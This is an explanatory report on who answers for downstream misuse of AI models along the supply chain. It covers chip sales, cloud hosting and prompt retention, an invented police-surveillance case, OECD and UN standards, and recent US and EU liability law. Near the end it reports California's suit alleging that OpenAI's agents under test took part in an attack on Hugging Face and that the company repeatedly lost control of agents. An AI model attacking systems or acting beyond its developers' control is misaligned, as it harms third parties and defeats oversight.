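# Supply-chain accountability and access monitoring for AI model and compute providers

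## Who stands between an AI supplier and the person who uses the system?

A police analyst or hospital clerk who uses an AI tool is usually working with a product that one company built around another company's model, which runs on servers and chips from other firms. Researchers call this arrangement the AI supply chain. Supply-chain accountability concerns which of these firms should answer for it when somebody uses the finished product to do harm.

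Downstream misuse is harmful or forbidden use of a product by someone further along the supply chain than its supplier. Access monitoring is any practice by which a supplier checks who uses its service, how much, or for what. Together they raise three questions: who is accountable for the misuse, what a supplier could have noticed, and what harm monitoring would have done to privacy and competition. The answers depend on who sells what to whom and what records each seller keeps.

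### The links of the chain

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's work with AI, and they call the recipient "downstream". They started from 36 developers of large general-purpose models, gathered more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract business relationships from them. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after they drop those that rarely appear. Public documents leave out private deals, and coverage is densest around the big developers, so the map probably misses many of the small contractors and resellers near the users.

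A typical service passes through most of the parties in the table below. In the table, "compute" means the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models.

| Link | What it sells | Whom it has a contract with | What records it ordinarily holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | AI chips | Distributors, server makers, large cloud companies | Orders and shipments to direct buyers |
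| Chip reseller | Chips, or servers that contain them | A supplier above, a data centre or cloud company below | Invoices and delivery addresses |
| Data centre | Space, power and cooling | The owner of the servers | Leases, power use, entry logs |
| Cloud company | Compute by the hour | The account holder | Account, payment, machines hired and for how long |
| Model developer | Use of a trained model | The hosting platform, the account holder, or both | Prompts and answers if it runs the service itself; otherwise far less |
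| Hosting platform | Access to many developers' models | The account holder | Account, number and size of requests, sometimes their content |
| Integrator | A finished tool | The platform above, the client below | The client's name and order, the tool's design, often its logs |
| Client | Its own service, if any | The integrator, its own staff | Who used the tool, on whom and why |
| End user | Usually nothing | The client, as employee or customer | Personal notes and results |

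A chip maker knows its direct buyers but not much about the customers beyond them. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing for fiscal year 2026, lists distributors, server makers, cloud companies, AI model makers and system integrators as direct customers, separate from indirect ones. Much of the world's server assembly takes place in Taiwan, and NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered there was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Since the largest seller of AI chips has to estimate which continent its products end up on, it is unlikely to know what each of them is used for.

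Compute providers, the firms that rent out computing power, come next. They range from the largest cloud companies to small specialists in AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) places them between the chip makers and the AI developers. According to the paper, they exist because training a large model requires thousands of chips in one place, with land, power and cooling to match, and most developers would rather rent such a facility than pay for it up front.

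Each link in the chain is a role, and one firm can fill several. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) lists four roles for infrastructure alone: developing the equipment, setting it up, making it available and running something on it. A company with an AI appliance in its own basement fills the last two. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon holds a stake in the model developer Anthropic worth roughly $74 billion on paper, will receive more than $100 billion from Anthropic over a decade for chips and cloud services, and sells Anthropic's model, Claude, to its own business customers. Amazon is therefore upstream of Anthropic as a supplier and downstream of it as a sales channel. Cen and colleagues prefer the term "network" because "upstream" has no clear meaning when firms form a closed loop. A chain still describes a single request from one user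 well enough.

The chain includes more kinds of company closer to the user. A reseller buys access to compute or to a model and sells it on. An integrator is a contractor that builds a supplier's model or cloud service into a product for its own client. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, mention exam-proctoring software for universities that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting software that repackaged OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes another layer of intermediaries, which adapt models, process data or monitor systems for other firms and typically never deal with an end user.

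Some chains are short. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that rely on another firm's model, and systems that a developer builds or adapts for a customer. His example combines the last two. A developer makes a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays, buys a voice-recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate their comments, and supplies the combined system to a hospital. The patient deals with the hospital, the hospital deals with the tool's developer, and only the developer deals with the voice-recognition company.

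Most firms in an AI supply chain can see only one or two steps in either direction, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon.

### Servers, requests and downloads

How much a supplier can see depends heavily on the form in which it hands over its product.

Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents servers and storage and runs its own software on them. The provider knows the account, the bill, and which machines ran for how long. It doesn't usually look at what the software does, although usage data can reveal a lot about the kind of job. *Governing Through the Cloud* uses the term "compute provider" only for flexible services like these and excludes those that offer a ready-made model. This distinction is sensible because the two kinds of supplier hold quite different records.

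A ready-made model usually comes through an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a supplier's model and receives answers. A firm that offers a model in this way, or through an app, is a model provider. The model stays with the supplier, so every prompt passes through the machines that run it, and whoever operates those machines can in principle count, filter, store or refuse each request. Suppliers at least count requests, because they bill by use. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that suppliers typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended. Reading prompts may not by itself identify the person using the system, because when a contractor's tool serves five hundred people, their requests commonly arrive under the contractor's single account.

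With an open-weight model, the customer downloads the trained parameters and runs them without the developer's involvement. The developer may know how many copies people have downloaded, but it doesn't see their prompts. If the customer runs the model on rented servers, the compute provider still has account and billing records. If the customer uses its own hardware, there are no such records, and the closest thing an outside party holds may be the invoice for the chips.

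The supplier therefore sees the most when access is through an API, in the middle of the range, and less at either end. The model alone does not determine the form of access. A cloud company can host an open-weight model and offer it through an API, and requests then pass through the machines of that supplier rather than the developer's. For this reason, Brown advises policymakers to consider how a model is released when they divide up responsibilities.

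### Who holds the contract and who holds the prompts

Many businesses get their models through a cloud company's catalogue. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a catalogue called Bedrock and publishes enough about how it works to show who contracts with whom and where records are kept.

AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the Claude models as "sold by Anthropic" and Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as "sold by AWS". A business that uses Claude on Bedrock therefore has an account with AWS but also accepts a licence from Anthropic. Anthropic's terms call that business the "Customer" and the people and firms it supplies with its own products "Users". Users are not parties to the agreement.

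The prompts stay with AWS. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model, and AWS copies the software that runs it into accounts that only AWS controls. The developer cannot access those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic therefore cannot read the requests of a business it has a contract with, and AWS handles those requests even though it did not make the model.

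Whether AWS keeps those requests is another matter. Lawyers and engineers distinguish customer content (the data, prompts, outputs and files that a customer stores or processes) from billing and usage records. Every supplier keeps the billing records. For content, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out rules that differ from model to model:

- With OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps the traffic that an automatic classifier flags, for up to 30 days.
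- With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, that rule does not apply.
- With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, unless the customer qualifies for an exemption.

AWS's *Data retention* also applies the last rule to Fable 5.2. It adds that AWS staff may review the stored material, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but Anthropic does not receive the material. AWS retains nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8.

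These arrangements can change quickly. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers had to agree to share data with Anthropic to use it on Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) quoted a customer with health records who asked whether it would now need a contract on patient data with Anthropic as well as the one it already had with AWS. AWS has since relabelled the sharing option as a legacy setting and says it passes no content to developers. An investigator might therefore have to approach different companies about a misuse in June and one in November.

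AWS customers can also get the same models by another route, the Claude Platform on AWS, so knowing that a firm "bought Claude from Amazon" is not enough to tell who has its prompts. On this route, AWS handles the login and billing while Anthropic runs the service. Both companies process data, and both sets of terms apply. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* attributes the difference between the routes to who operates the service, and notes that the data goes outside the AWS boundary. Anthropic requires prompts and answers for its strongest models to be kept for at least 30 days, and on this route Anthropic holds them.

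AI companies differ on whether to count a sale through a partner as entirely their own. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic books the full value of Claude sales through its cloud partners as revenue and treats the partners' cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of certain sales.

### An invented case: the contractor and the police force

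Suppose that a contractor with thirty employees makes search software for public bodies and wants to add an AI model. It already has an AWS account. Since October 2025, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced, most models in the catalogue have been open to every commercial account without a request. Claude is an exception and calls for a one-time form. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, the form asks for the company's name, website and industry, whether the intended users are internal or external, and what the uses will be. Access follows as soon as the customer submits it, and the first request to the model counts as acceptance of the licence. (One of the technical routes into Bedrock does not require the form at all.)

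The contractor ticks "external" and truthfully writes that it will search and summarise documents for public-sector clients, but the form has no field for naming those clients.

The contractor then builds a tool that answers questions about large collections of records, and sells it to a regional police force. An analyst there, who may never have heard of Anthropic, loads phone records and number-plate readings that the force collected without the required warrant. Over several weeks she uses the tool to work out whom three local journalists have been meeting. Her requests consist of names, times and places, and they reach the model under the contractor's account, mixed with those of its other clients.

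Each firm has only part of the relevant information. The chip maker has a record of a sale to a cloud company, years earlier. AWS has the contractor's account, its payments and the volume of its requests. It would normally also have the last 30 days of prompts if the contractor used Fable 5.2, but no prompts if it used Opus 4.8. Anthropic has a contract with the contractor and presumably the answers on the form. The contractor knows that its client is a police force, what the force ordered and perhaps, if it keeps logs, what the analyst typed. The surveillance is unlawful because there is no warrant, and that fact is recorded only in the police force's files, if anywhere.

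Who holds the records depends on the model and service the contractor chooses. If the contractor had chosen the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would have the prompts. If it had downloaded a Qwen model and run it on servers rented from AWS, AWS would have billing records for the servers, Alibaba would have nothing, and only the contractor and its client would have copies of the analyst's questions.

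## On what grounds can a distant supplier be held responsible?

The police force in the invented case broke the law and, on any view, should be held responsible. Whether the contractor, AWS, Anthropic or the chip maker should be too depends on the grounds for extending responsibility beyond the wrongdoer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution to the harm, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent it. Profit is another ground, and an economist would refine the test of capacity by asking who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

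### Five grounds and one police force

Every firm in the chain contributed in the loosest sense, since the tool could not have run without chips, servers and a model. Holding a firm responsible therefore requires a threshold for how much it contributed. The analyst could have gone through the phone records by hand, so the model probably saved her weeks of work but did not make the surveillance possible. The contractor contributed more than the firms above it in the chain, because it turned a general model into a tool for searching records and sold that tool to the police.

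Only the police force knew that there was no warrant. If the contractor used Fable 5.2, AWS would have stored prompts containing the journalists' names, but storing text that nobody has read barely counts as knowledge, and the prompts probably wouldn't mention warrants. A test of actual knowledge would also reward suppliers for not looking, so it makes more sense to ask what a firm would have learned from reasonable enquiries. This test counts against the contractor, which knew that its client was a police force and could have asked what legal authority the force had for its records.

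If control is the ground for responsibility, some companies further up the supply chain can also be held responsible. AWS can suspend the contractor's account and Anthropic can presumably end its licence, though either step would also cut off the contractor's other clients. The contractor can cut off just the one client. The chip maker sold its chips years ago and has no practical control over what the police do with them.

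Everyone in the chain made money. The contractor probably earned the most from this sale, while AWS and Anthropic received small fees for each request. Profit alone is a weak ground for responsibility, because the firm that cleans the police station profits too. Profit matters more when a supplier keeps collecting fees after learning of the abuse.

Lawyers call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". In this case it is the force, which could have checked for a warrant in minutes but had no wish to. The contractor comes next, because it could make its tool require a case number and a warrant reference before searching for a named person. AWS would have to search its customers' traffic, which doesn't show whether there was a warrant. The order could change for a different harm. If the clients of hundreds of contractors exploited the same gap in Claude's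 safeguards, Anthropic could close it once for all of them.

All five grounds apply to the contractor, but they apply unevenly to the firms above it. AWS has a lot of control and little knowledge. Anthropic has a contract but can't see the prompts. The chip maker has only a remote contribution and a past profit. The grounds could be combined. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 paper on hostile operations by states, proposes scaling the legal duties of compute and cloud providers to the severity and likelihood of the harm, and to each provider's knowledge, control, reasonably available means, and leverage over the customer. Under this approach, AWS would have few duties in the police case until somebody alerted it, and much greater duties afterwards.

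### Why no firm has the whole picture

Some of this disagreement comes from how AI services work. Cobbe and colleagues start from the older "problem of many hands": when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to assign responsibility to any one of them. Helen Nissenbaum applied this to computing in 1996, when software companies typically assembled finished products from their own and other people's parts. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in today's supply chains, each supplier keeps running and controlling its own component while others build on it. Several organisations produce the result together, and typically none of them has overall control.

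The participants can also change from one use to the next. In one of their examples, a service detects a face in a video and passes the image to a second service, which identifies the person. The match triggers a third service, which raises an alert. If the first service finds no face, the other two are never used. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell who was involved until after the event.

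Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as an arrangement in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. The arrangement fails if the forum calls the wrong actor to account. This is likely because few firms can see more than a step or two along the supply chain, a limit called the accountability horizon. The limit also undermines risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a model was made and how people will use it. Often the supplier knows only the first and the customer only the second.

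Cobbe and colleagues recommend know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish a customer's identity and purpose, and technical monitoring for misuse, but they expect these measures to let suppliers see only one or two steps further along the supply chain. In the police case, AWS could have seen one step further that the contractor served a police force, but not what the analyst was doing.

The paper distinguishes firms that perform a core function from those that provide only supporting services that make no real difference to the outcome, so it does not conclude that everyone is equally responsible. It calls for particular attention to the few companies on which many chains depend, primarily Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The paper is a conceptual analysis and offers no procedure for working out each firm's share of responsibility.

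### How engineers come to see harm as someone else's task

People inside these firms also decide how far to look for possible harms. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI workers about which possible harms they saw as theirs to address. The participants came from eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, and from universities and open-source projects on four continents.

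The participants often acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought that dealing with it was another person's job, almost always somewhere else in the chain. Their reasons varied with their position:

- Those who made general tools tended to regard them as neutral. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turned the pipe into gun barrels: "I didn't make the gun."
- An engineer in the middle of the chain, who built translation demonstrations out of existing parts, took no full responsibility for the framework beneath them. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and placed final responsibility with the client.
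- A technical lead close to the users, whose company made virtual-reality services for defence clients, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude largely to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody needs to understand the whole. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, adds that modularity scatters the knowledge needed for ethical questions, which makes it harder for anyone to feel responsible. The engineers did consider harms within their own part. A military AI researcher worried about measurable bias in a weapon but was less concerned about bias in whom his customers chose to target with it.

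Growth had a similar effect. One participant knew all his current clients and was confident that none did harm, but he expected to lose track of them once he had 10,000.

The same interviews contain evidence that upstream firms can act when they want to, and that they have more influence than the pipe-maker's argument implies. One company cancelled a contract after press reports that the customer was using its framework unethically. Another team removed parts of its tools that made it too easy to turn face detection into face recognition. A third let a project lapse after an engineer watched the client's videos and realised that the system would log garment workers' breaks during 15-hour days.

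The sample was small, came partly from the researchers' own contacts and included only one woman, so it cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. But they show how a chain of well-meaning people can leave a task undone, and why a general instruction to "consider misuse" may achieve little if it gives no specific person the time or authority to do so.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

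The most widely accepted attempt to grade responsibility is the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles, which are not a treaty, distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm and set different expectations for each.

| The company's involvement | What it should do | Should it help to repair the harm? |
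|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Yes |
| Its products, services or operations are directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails | It may, but the Principles do not require it |

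Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of the party causing the harm. Before ending a business relationship, a company should weigh how severe the abuse is, how much the company depends on the other party, and whether leaving would itself hurt people. If it stays, it should be able to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm.

Ignorance is a poor excuse under the Principles, because companies of every size should carry out due diligence, which means investigating what harm might result from a business relationship, both before and during it. A company with too many relationships to examine may start where the risk to people is greatest. Benefiting from another's abuse is not one of the three categories, though the commentary notes that people may regard a company as complicit if it seems to benefit.

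The Principles leave open how much help counts as a contribution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has since applied the scheme to AI in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026). The guidance lists compute providers, cloud companies and chip manufacturers among the firms that should carry out due diligence, alongside those that develop, deploy or use AI systems. It is voluntary, and most of its examples concern developers and deployers, so it is less useful in practice to compute providers. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the civil-society group OECD Watch criticises the guidance for failing to identify many of the risks to people and the environment.

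The OECD nevertheless offers a useful test of contribution. A firm contributes to harm if it causes, facilitates or incentivises another's harmful act, and the contribution must be substantial. The OECD gives the example of a company selling worker-monitoring software that flags staff who often criticise their employer and lacks sufficient safeguards. One buyer, which has reportedly been in trouble for union-busting and covert monitoring, uses the software to identify union organisers and dismiss them. The seller contributed to this harm because the intended use was likely to do harm and the customer's record made harm more likely. In a second example, a university obtains the same software for a productivity study and secretly monitors its own staff. Here the seller did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the stated purpose was harmless and nothing marked the customer as high-risk.

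The contractor's responsibility in the police case therefore depends on two facts an investigator could check. If it sold an ordinary document-search tool to a force with a clean record, it resembles the seller in the university example. If it designed the tool to map people's contacts, or knew that the force had spied on journalists before, it probably contributed to the harm and should help repair it. AWS and Anthropic seem at most directly linked to the harm. The chip maker's link is more doubtful, since several sales separate it from the police.

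These positions can change. According to the OECD, a firm that is merely linked to a harm may become a contributor if it carries on and does nothing to reduce the risk. If a newspaper exposed the surveillance and AWS and Anthropic kept serving the contractor without asking questions, their case would be much weaker than before the article. The OECD also notes that a supplier can keep some leverage after a sale by restricting updates, customer support or the servers a system runs on. This option is open to AWS but hardly to the chip maker.

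### Is an AI supplier like an electricity company?

People often defend general-purpose suppliers by comparing them to electricity companies, which nobody blames when a burglar plugs in a drill. The comparison has some merit for chips, and for rented servers whose owner doesn't look at what runs on them. The OECD's university example supports a limited version of this defence, in which a supplier that had no warning signs has not contributed to harm merely because its product proved useful for causing it.

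The comparison with an electricity company fits a hosted model poorly. An electricity company generally has to serve anyone who pays, and it sets few conditions on how customers use the power. Anthropic asks customers what they will use its model for, and AWS runs automatic classifiers on some of the traffic. Cobbe and colleagues point out that AI providers reserve the right to set terms of use and to change or withdraw a service at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for what is done with it. A firm with this much control can't fairly claim to be as blameless as one with none. Cloud companies can also restrict service because of a customer's purposes, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after a review.

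Even actual utilities are sometimes held responsible for how their services are used. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* mentions that the US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom, a phone company, $1 million for transmitting AI-generated calls that imitated President Biden.

If most organisations come to depend on a handful of AI suppliers, those suppliers' opinions of their customers will give them private power over those customers, and a mistaken cut-off could do serious damage. This is a good reason to require suppliers to have evidence before they act and to respond proportionately, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence of serious abuse.

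### Does sharing responsibility dissolve it?

The opposite worry is that sharing responsibility among everyone leaves no one accountable. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability can become so diluted among roles and teams that nobody can be identified as answerable, and finds similar gaps between organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain, as the engineers who spoke to Widder and Nafus were already doing.

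The usual reply is that each party's share of responsibility can be specified, and the shares can differ. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible and add duties for developers and integrators where they shape the risk. The OECD states that each enterprise should do its part and that one enterprise's responsibility should not shift to others. For cases where nobody can determine who caused what, a review in the legal journal Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper points to existing legal models such as joint-and-several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties.

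The worry is justified when "shared responsibility" means only that everybody should be careful, but it is much weaker when each firm has a task that an outsider can check. In the police case, the contractor could be required to record the client's legal authority, Anthropic to ask which kinds of public body its customers serve, and AWS to investigate a credible complaint within a set time. If AWS then ignored a complaint, it could not defend itself by pointing to the contractor's failure. The UN and OECD standards support this kind of division but cannot compel it, so a firm that ignores them may face no penalty unless a law or a contract imposes the same duty.

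## When does the law make a supplier answer for its customers?

The journalists in the police case could not enforce the UN or OECD standards against anyone. To win damages from the contractor, AWS or Anthropic, they would need a legal rule that covers suppliers as well as the police force, and they would have to prove whatever it requires. A firm has secondary liability for somebody else's wrong and direct liability for its own. US courts have recently made secondary liability much harder to establish. The European Union relies more on legislated duties, many of which only a regulator can enforce.

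### Negligence and foreseeable misuse

In most US states, a person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm courts compensate. This is direct liability because the fault is the supplier's own carelessness, but the supplier will usually argue that it had no duty to control the customer and that the customer's deliberate crime caused the harm. Courts make exceptions when the crime was foreseeable and the defendant made it more likely, or when the defendant gave something dangerous to a person it had reason to distrust.

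Any supplier of a general-purpose model can foresee that somebody will misuse it, but that alone is rarely enough to make the supplier liable. A court is more likely to be persuaded by a complaint about the particular customer, earlier incidents of the same kind, or an internal test in which the model readily gave the harmful help. AI developers produce a lot of this last type of evidence because they test their models for dangerous abilities and often publish the results.

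Few courts have considered how far up an AI supply chain liability for negligence extends. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google over her son's suicide, alleging that Google had supplied technology to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including claims against Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

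### Knowingly helping a wrongdoer

A supplier can also be liable for aiding and abetting, or helping another person commit a wrong. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). After a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law that covers anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money.

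The Court applied a three-part test. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrong, the defendant must have been generally aware of its role in something unlawful, and it must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. The family met the first two requirements but not the third. The companies had offered ISIS the same service as everybody else, their recommendation algorithms treated its posts like any others, and nobody alleged that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. The claim therefore rested on the companies' failure to remove ISIS accounts, and the justices unanimously held that liability for such inaction requires an especially strong showing of both assistance and guilty knowledge. The family had identified no duty to cut off customers who use a service for illicit ends, and even if one had existed, breaching it would not have turned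 distant inaction into knowing and substantial help.

Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together under this test, so a defendant that helped a great deal may be liable on weaker proof of what it knew. It need not have known every detail of the plan. Mentzer (2025), in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that the outcome of the case ultimately depended on inaction and that the state of mind the law requires remains unclear. Justice Jackson wrote separately that the ruling was "narrow in important respects". *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, a comment in a University of Chicago law journal, treats her remark as a sign of how many gaps remain.

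AI suppliers fall into one of those gaps. A company that rents out servers is much like the platforms in *Taamneh*, but a hosted model writes the answer that the wrongdoer uses. A victim could argue that this is active help. The supplier would reply that the model answers everyone the same way, so the wrongdoer got no special treatment. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Supreme Court has not chosen between them.

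### Cox v. Sony and the supplier that knew

The platforms in the ISIS case knew only in general terms that ISIS used their services. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the supplier had received warnings about specific accounts and still won.

Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the music industry sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share copyrighted music. Cox warned subscribers, suspended some and threatened termination after 13 notices. It terminated 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified, but a jury ordered it to pay $1 billion.

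The Supreme Court threw out the verdict in March 2026. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, the copyright version of helping a wrongdoer. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that the provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its product as a tool for copying music illegally.
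- The provider sold a service with no substantial lawful use.

Cox had done neither, and continuing to serve particular subscribers it knew would infringe again was not enough to make it liable. The majority reasoned that Congress normally creates secondary liability explicitly and had not done so in the Copyright Act, so the Court should not go beyond the two forms it had already recognised.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but not with this limit. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may be liable even without wanting anyone shot. Cox would not have been liable under this approach either. A notice identified only an internet connection, which a whole household or a coffee shop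 might share, so Cox did not know enough about any particular infringement. Sotomayor compared the case with Mexico's lawsuit against US gun makers, which failed in 2025. The gun makers knew that some dealers sold to traffickers, but Mexico had not tied the makers to any particular sale.

Law professor Tyler Ochoa makes the best criticism of the majority's reasoning in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). The Court relied on a 1984 case about video recorders, whose maker had no further contact with its customers after the sale. Ochoa points out that a service provider deals with its customers continuously and can stop serving one once it learns what that customer is doing. This objection is even stronger for a hosted AI model, because the supplier can refuse a single request and leave the rest of the account alone.

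*Cox* is a copyright ruling and does not directly govern a suit over fraud or surveillance. But in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects it to make lawsuits harder to win against firms whose tools some people use to infringe copyright, and gives generative AI as an example.

Copyright law can also hold a supplier vicariously liable for its customers' infringement, and the ruling did not change that. The supplier need not have known about the infringement, but it must have had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and must have profited directly from the infringement. A lower court had already rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. A model provider that can block requests and charges for each one fits the test better than Cox did,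 although the same court required evidence that the infringement itself had attracted customers or led them to pay more.

### When the customer is a foreign government

The case closest to the police example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, alleged that the American network company Cisco had developed surveillance technology that let the Chinese government find and arrest them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, the 13 plaintiffs said that Cisco had worked closely with China on a system called Golden Shield. Cisco denied wrongdoing and said that it does not customise products to facilitate repression.

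The Court decided the case without ruling on what Cisco had done. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners bring certain claims under international law in US courts. In June 2026 the majority held that judges may not create new rights to sue under that statute, which rules out liability for aiding and abetting. It also held that a 1991 law on torture covers those who subject a person to torture but not those who assist them.

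*Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, a law firm's memorandum (Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the ruling largely closes US federal courts to such claims against multinational companies. Former detainees of the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had sued the contractor CACI under the same 1789 statute, and within three weeks of the ruling CACI (2026) filed a brief arguing that it barred their claims too. Ordinary claims under state law remain possible, but a victim abroad may struggle to bring one.

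### Does Section 230 protect AI suppliers?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, may block even a victim's good claim. To use it, a supplier must show that it provides an online service, that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and that somebody else provided that information. Section 230 does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so Cox could not use it.

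The third condition is the difficult one for model providers because, under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating information counts as one of its sources. If a user pastes in a defamatory article and the service only stores it, the information is the user's, but if the model writes a new defamatory article, it is hard to say the developer had no part in creating it. The developer can argue that the user's prompt determined the output, and that argument is stronger when the model only translates or summarises what the user supplied.

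In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a companion to the ISIS case, the lower court held that Section 230 barred most of the claims. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Twitter v. Taamneh* recounts that the Supreme Court left the Section 230 issue unresolved because most of the claims would fail anyway. At the hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the statute's protection, but remarks at a hearing are not binding.

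A compute provider has a better claim to Section 230 protection than a model developer, since it stores and runs material that customers supply. But Section 230 covers only claims that treat a firm as a publisher. When the harm is secretly tracking a person, nobody has published anything, so the statute may not apply.

### Suits over the supplier's own conduct

These obstacles concern other people's acts, so victims and prosecutors have good reason to sue over what the supplier itself did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this on 16 November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's own AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, and no customer was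 involved.

California therefore doesn't need to prove that OpenAI knowingly helped a wrongdoer. It alleges unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, including deceptive statements about safety, and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", so foreseeability matters here too, but as a test of the company's own precautions. California wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities.

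OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The distinction is less clear when a customer causes the harm. A victim can argue that the developer itself did wrong by designing its model badly, or by promising to watch for misuse and then failing to do so. Victims also argue this way when they sue a developer for not warning the police about a dangerous user. Courts may not accept that the wrong was the developer's own, especially if it only kept serving a customer. A false public promise about monitoring is a stronger basis for a claim, because the developer made the promise itself.

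### The European Union's duties along the chain

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm's duties depend on its role. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including some for policing, and fall mainly on the "provider", the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Under Article 25, another firm takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Firms that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access they will give it.

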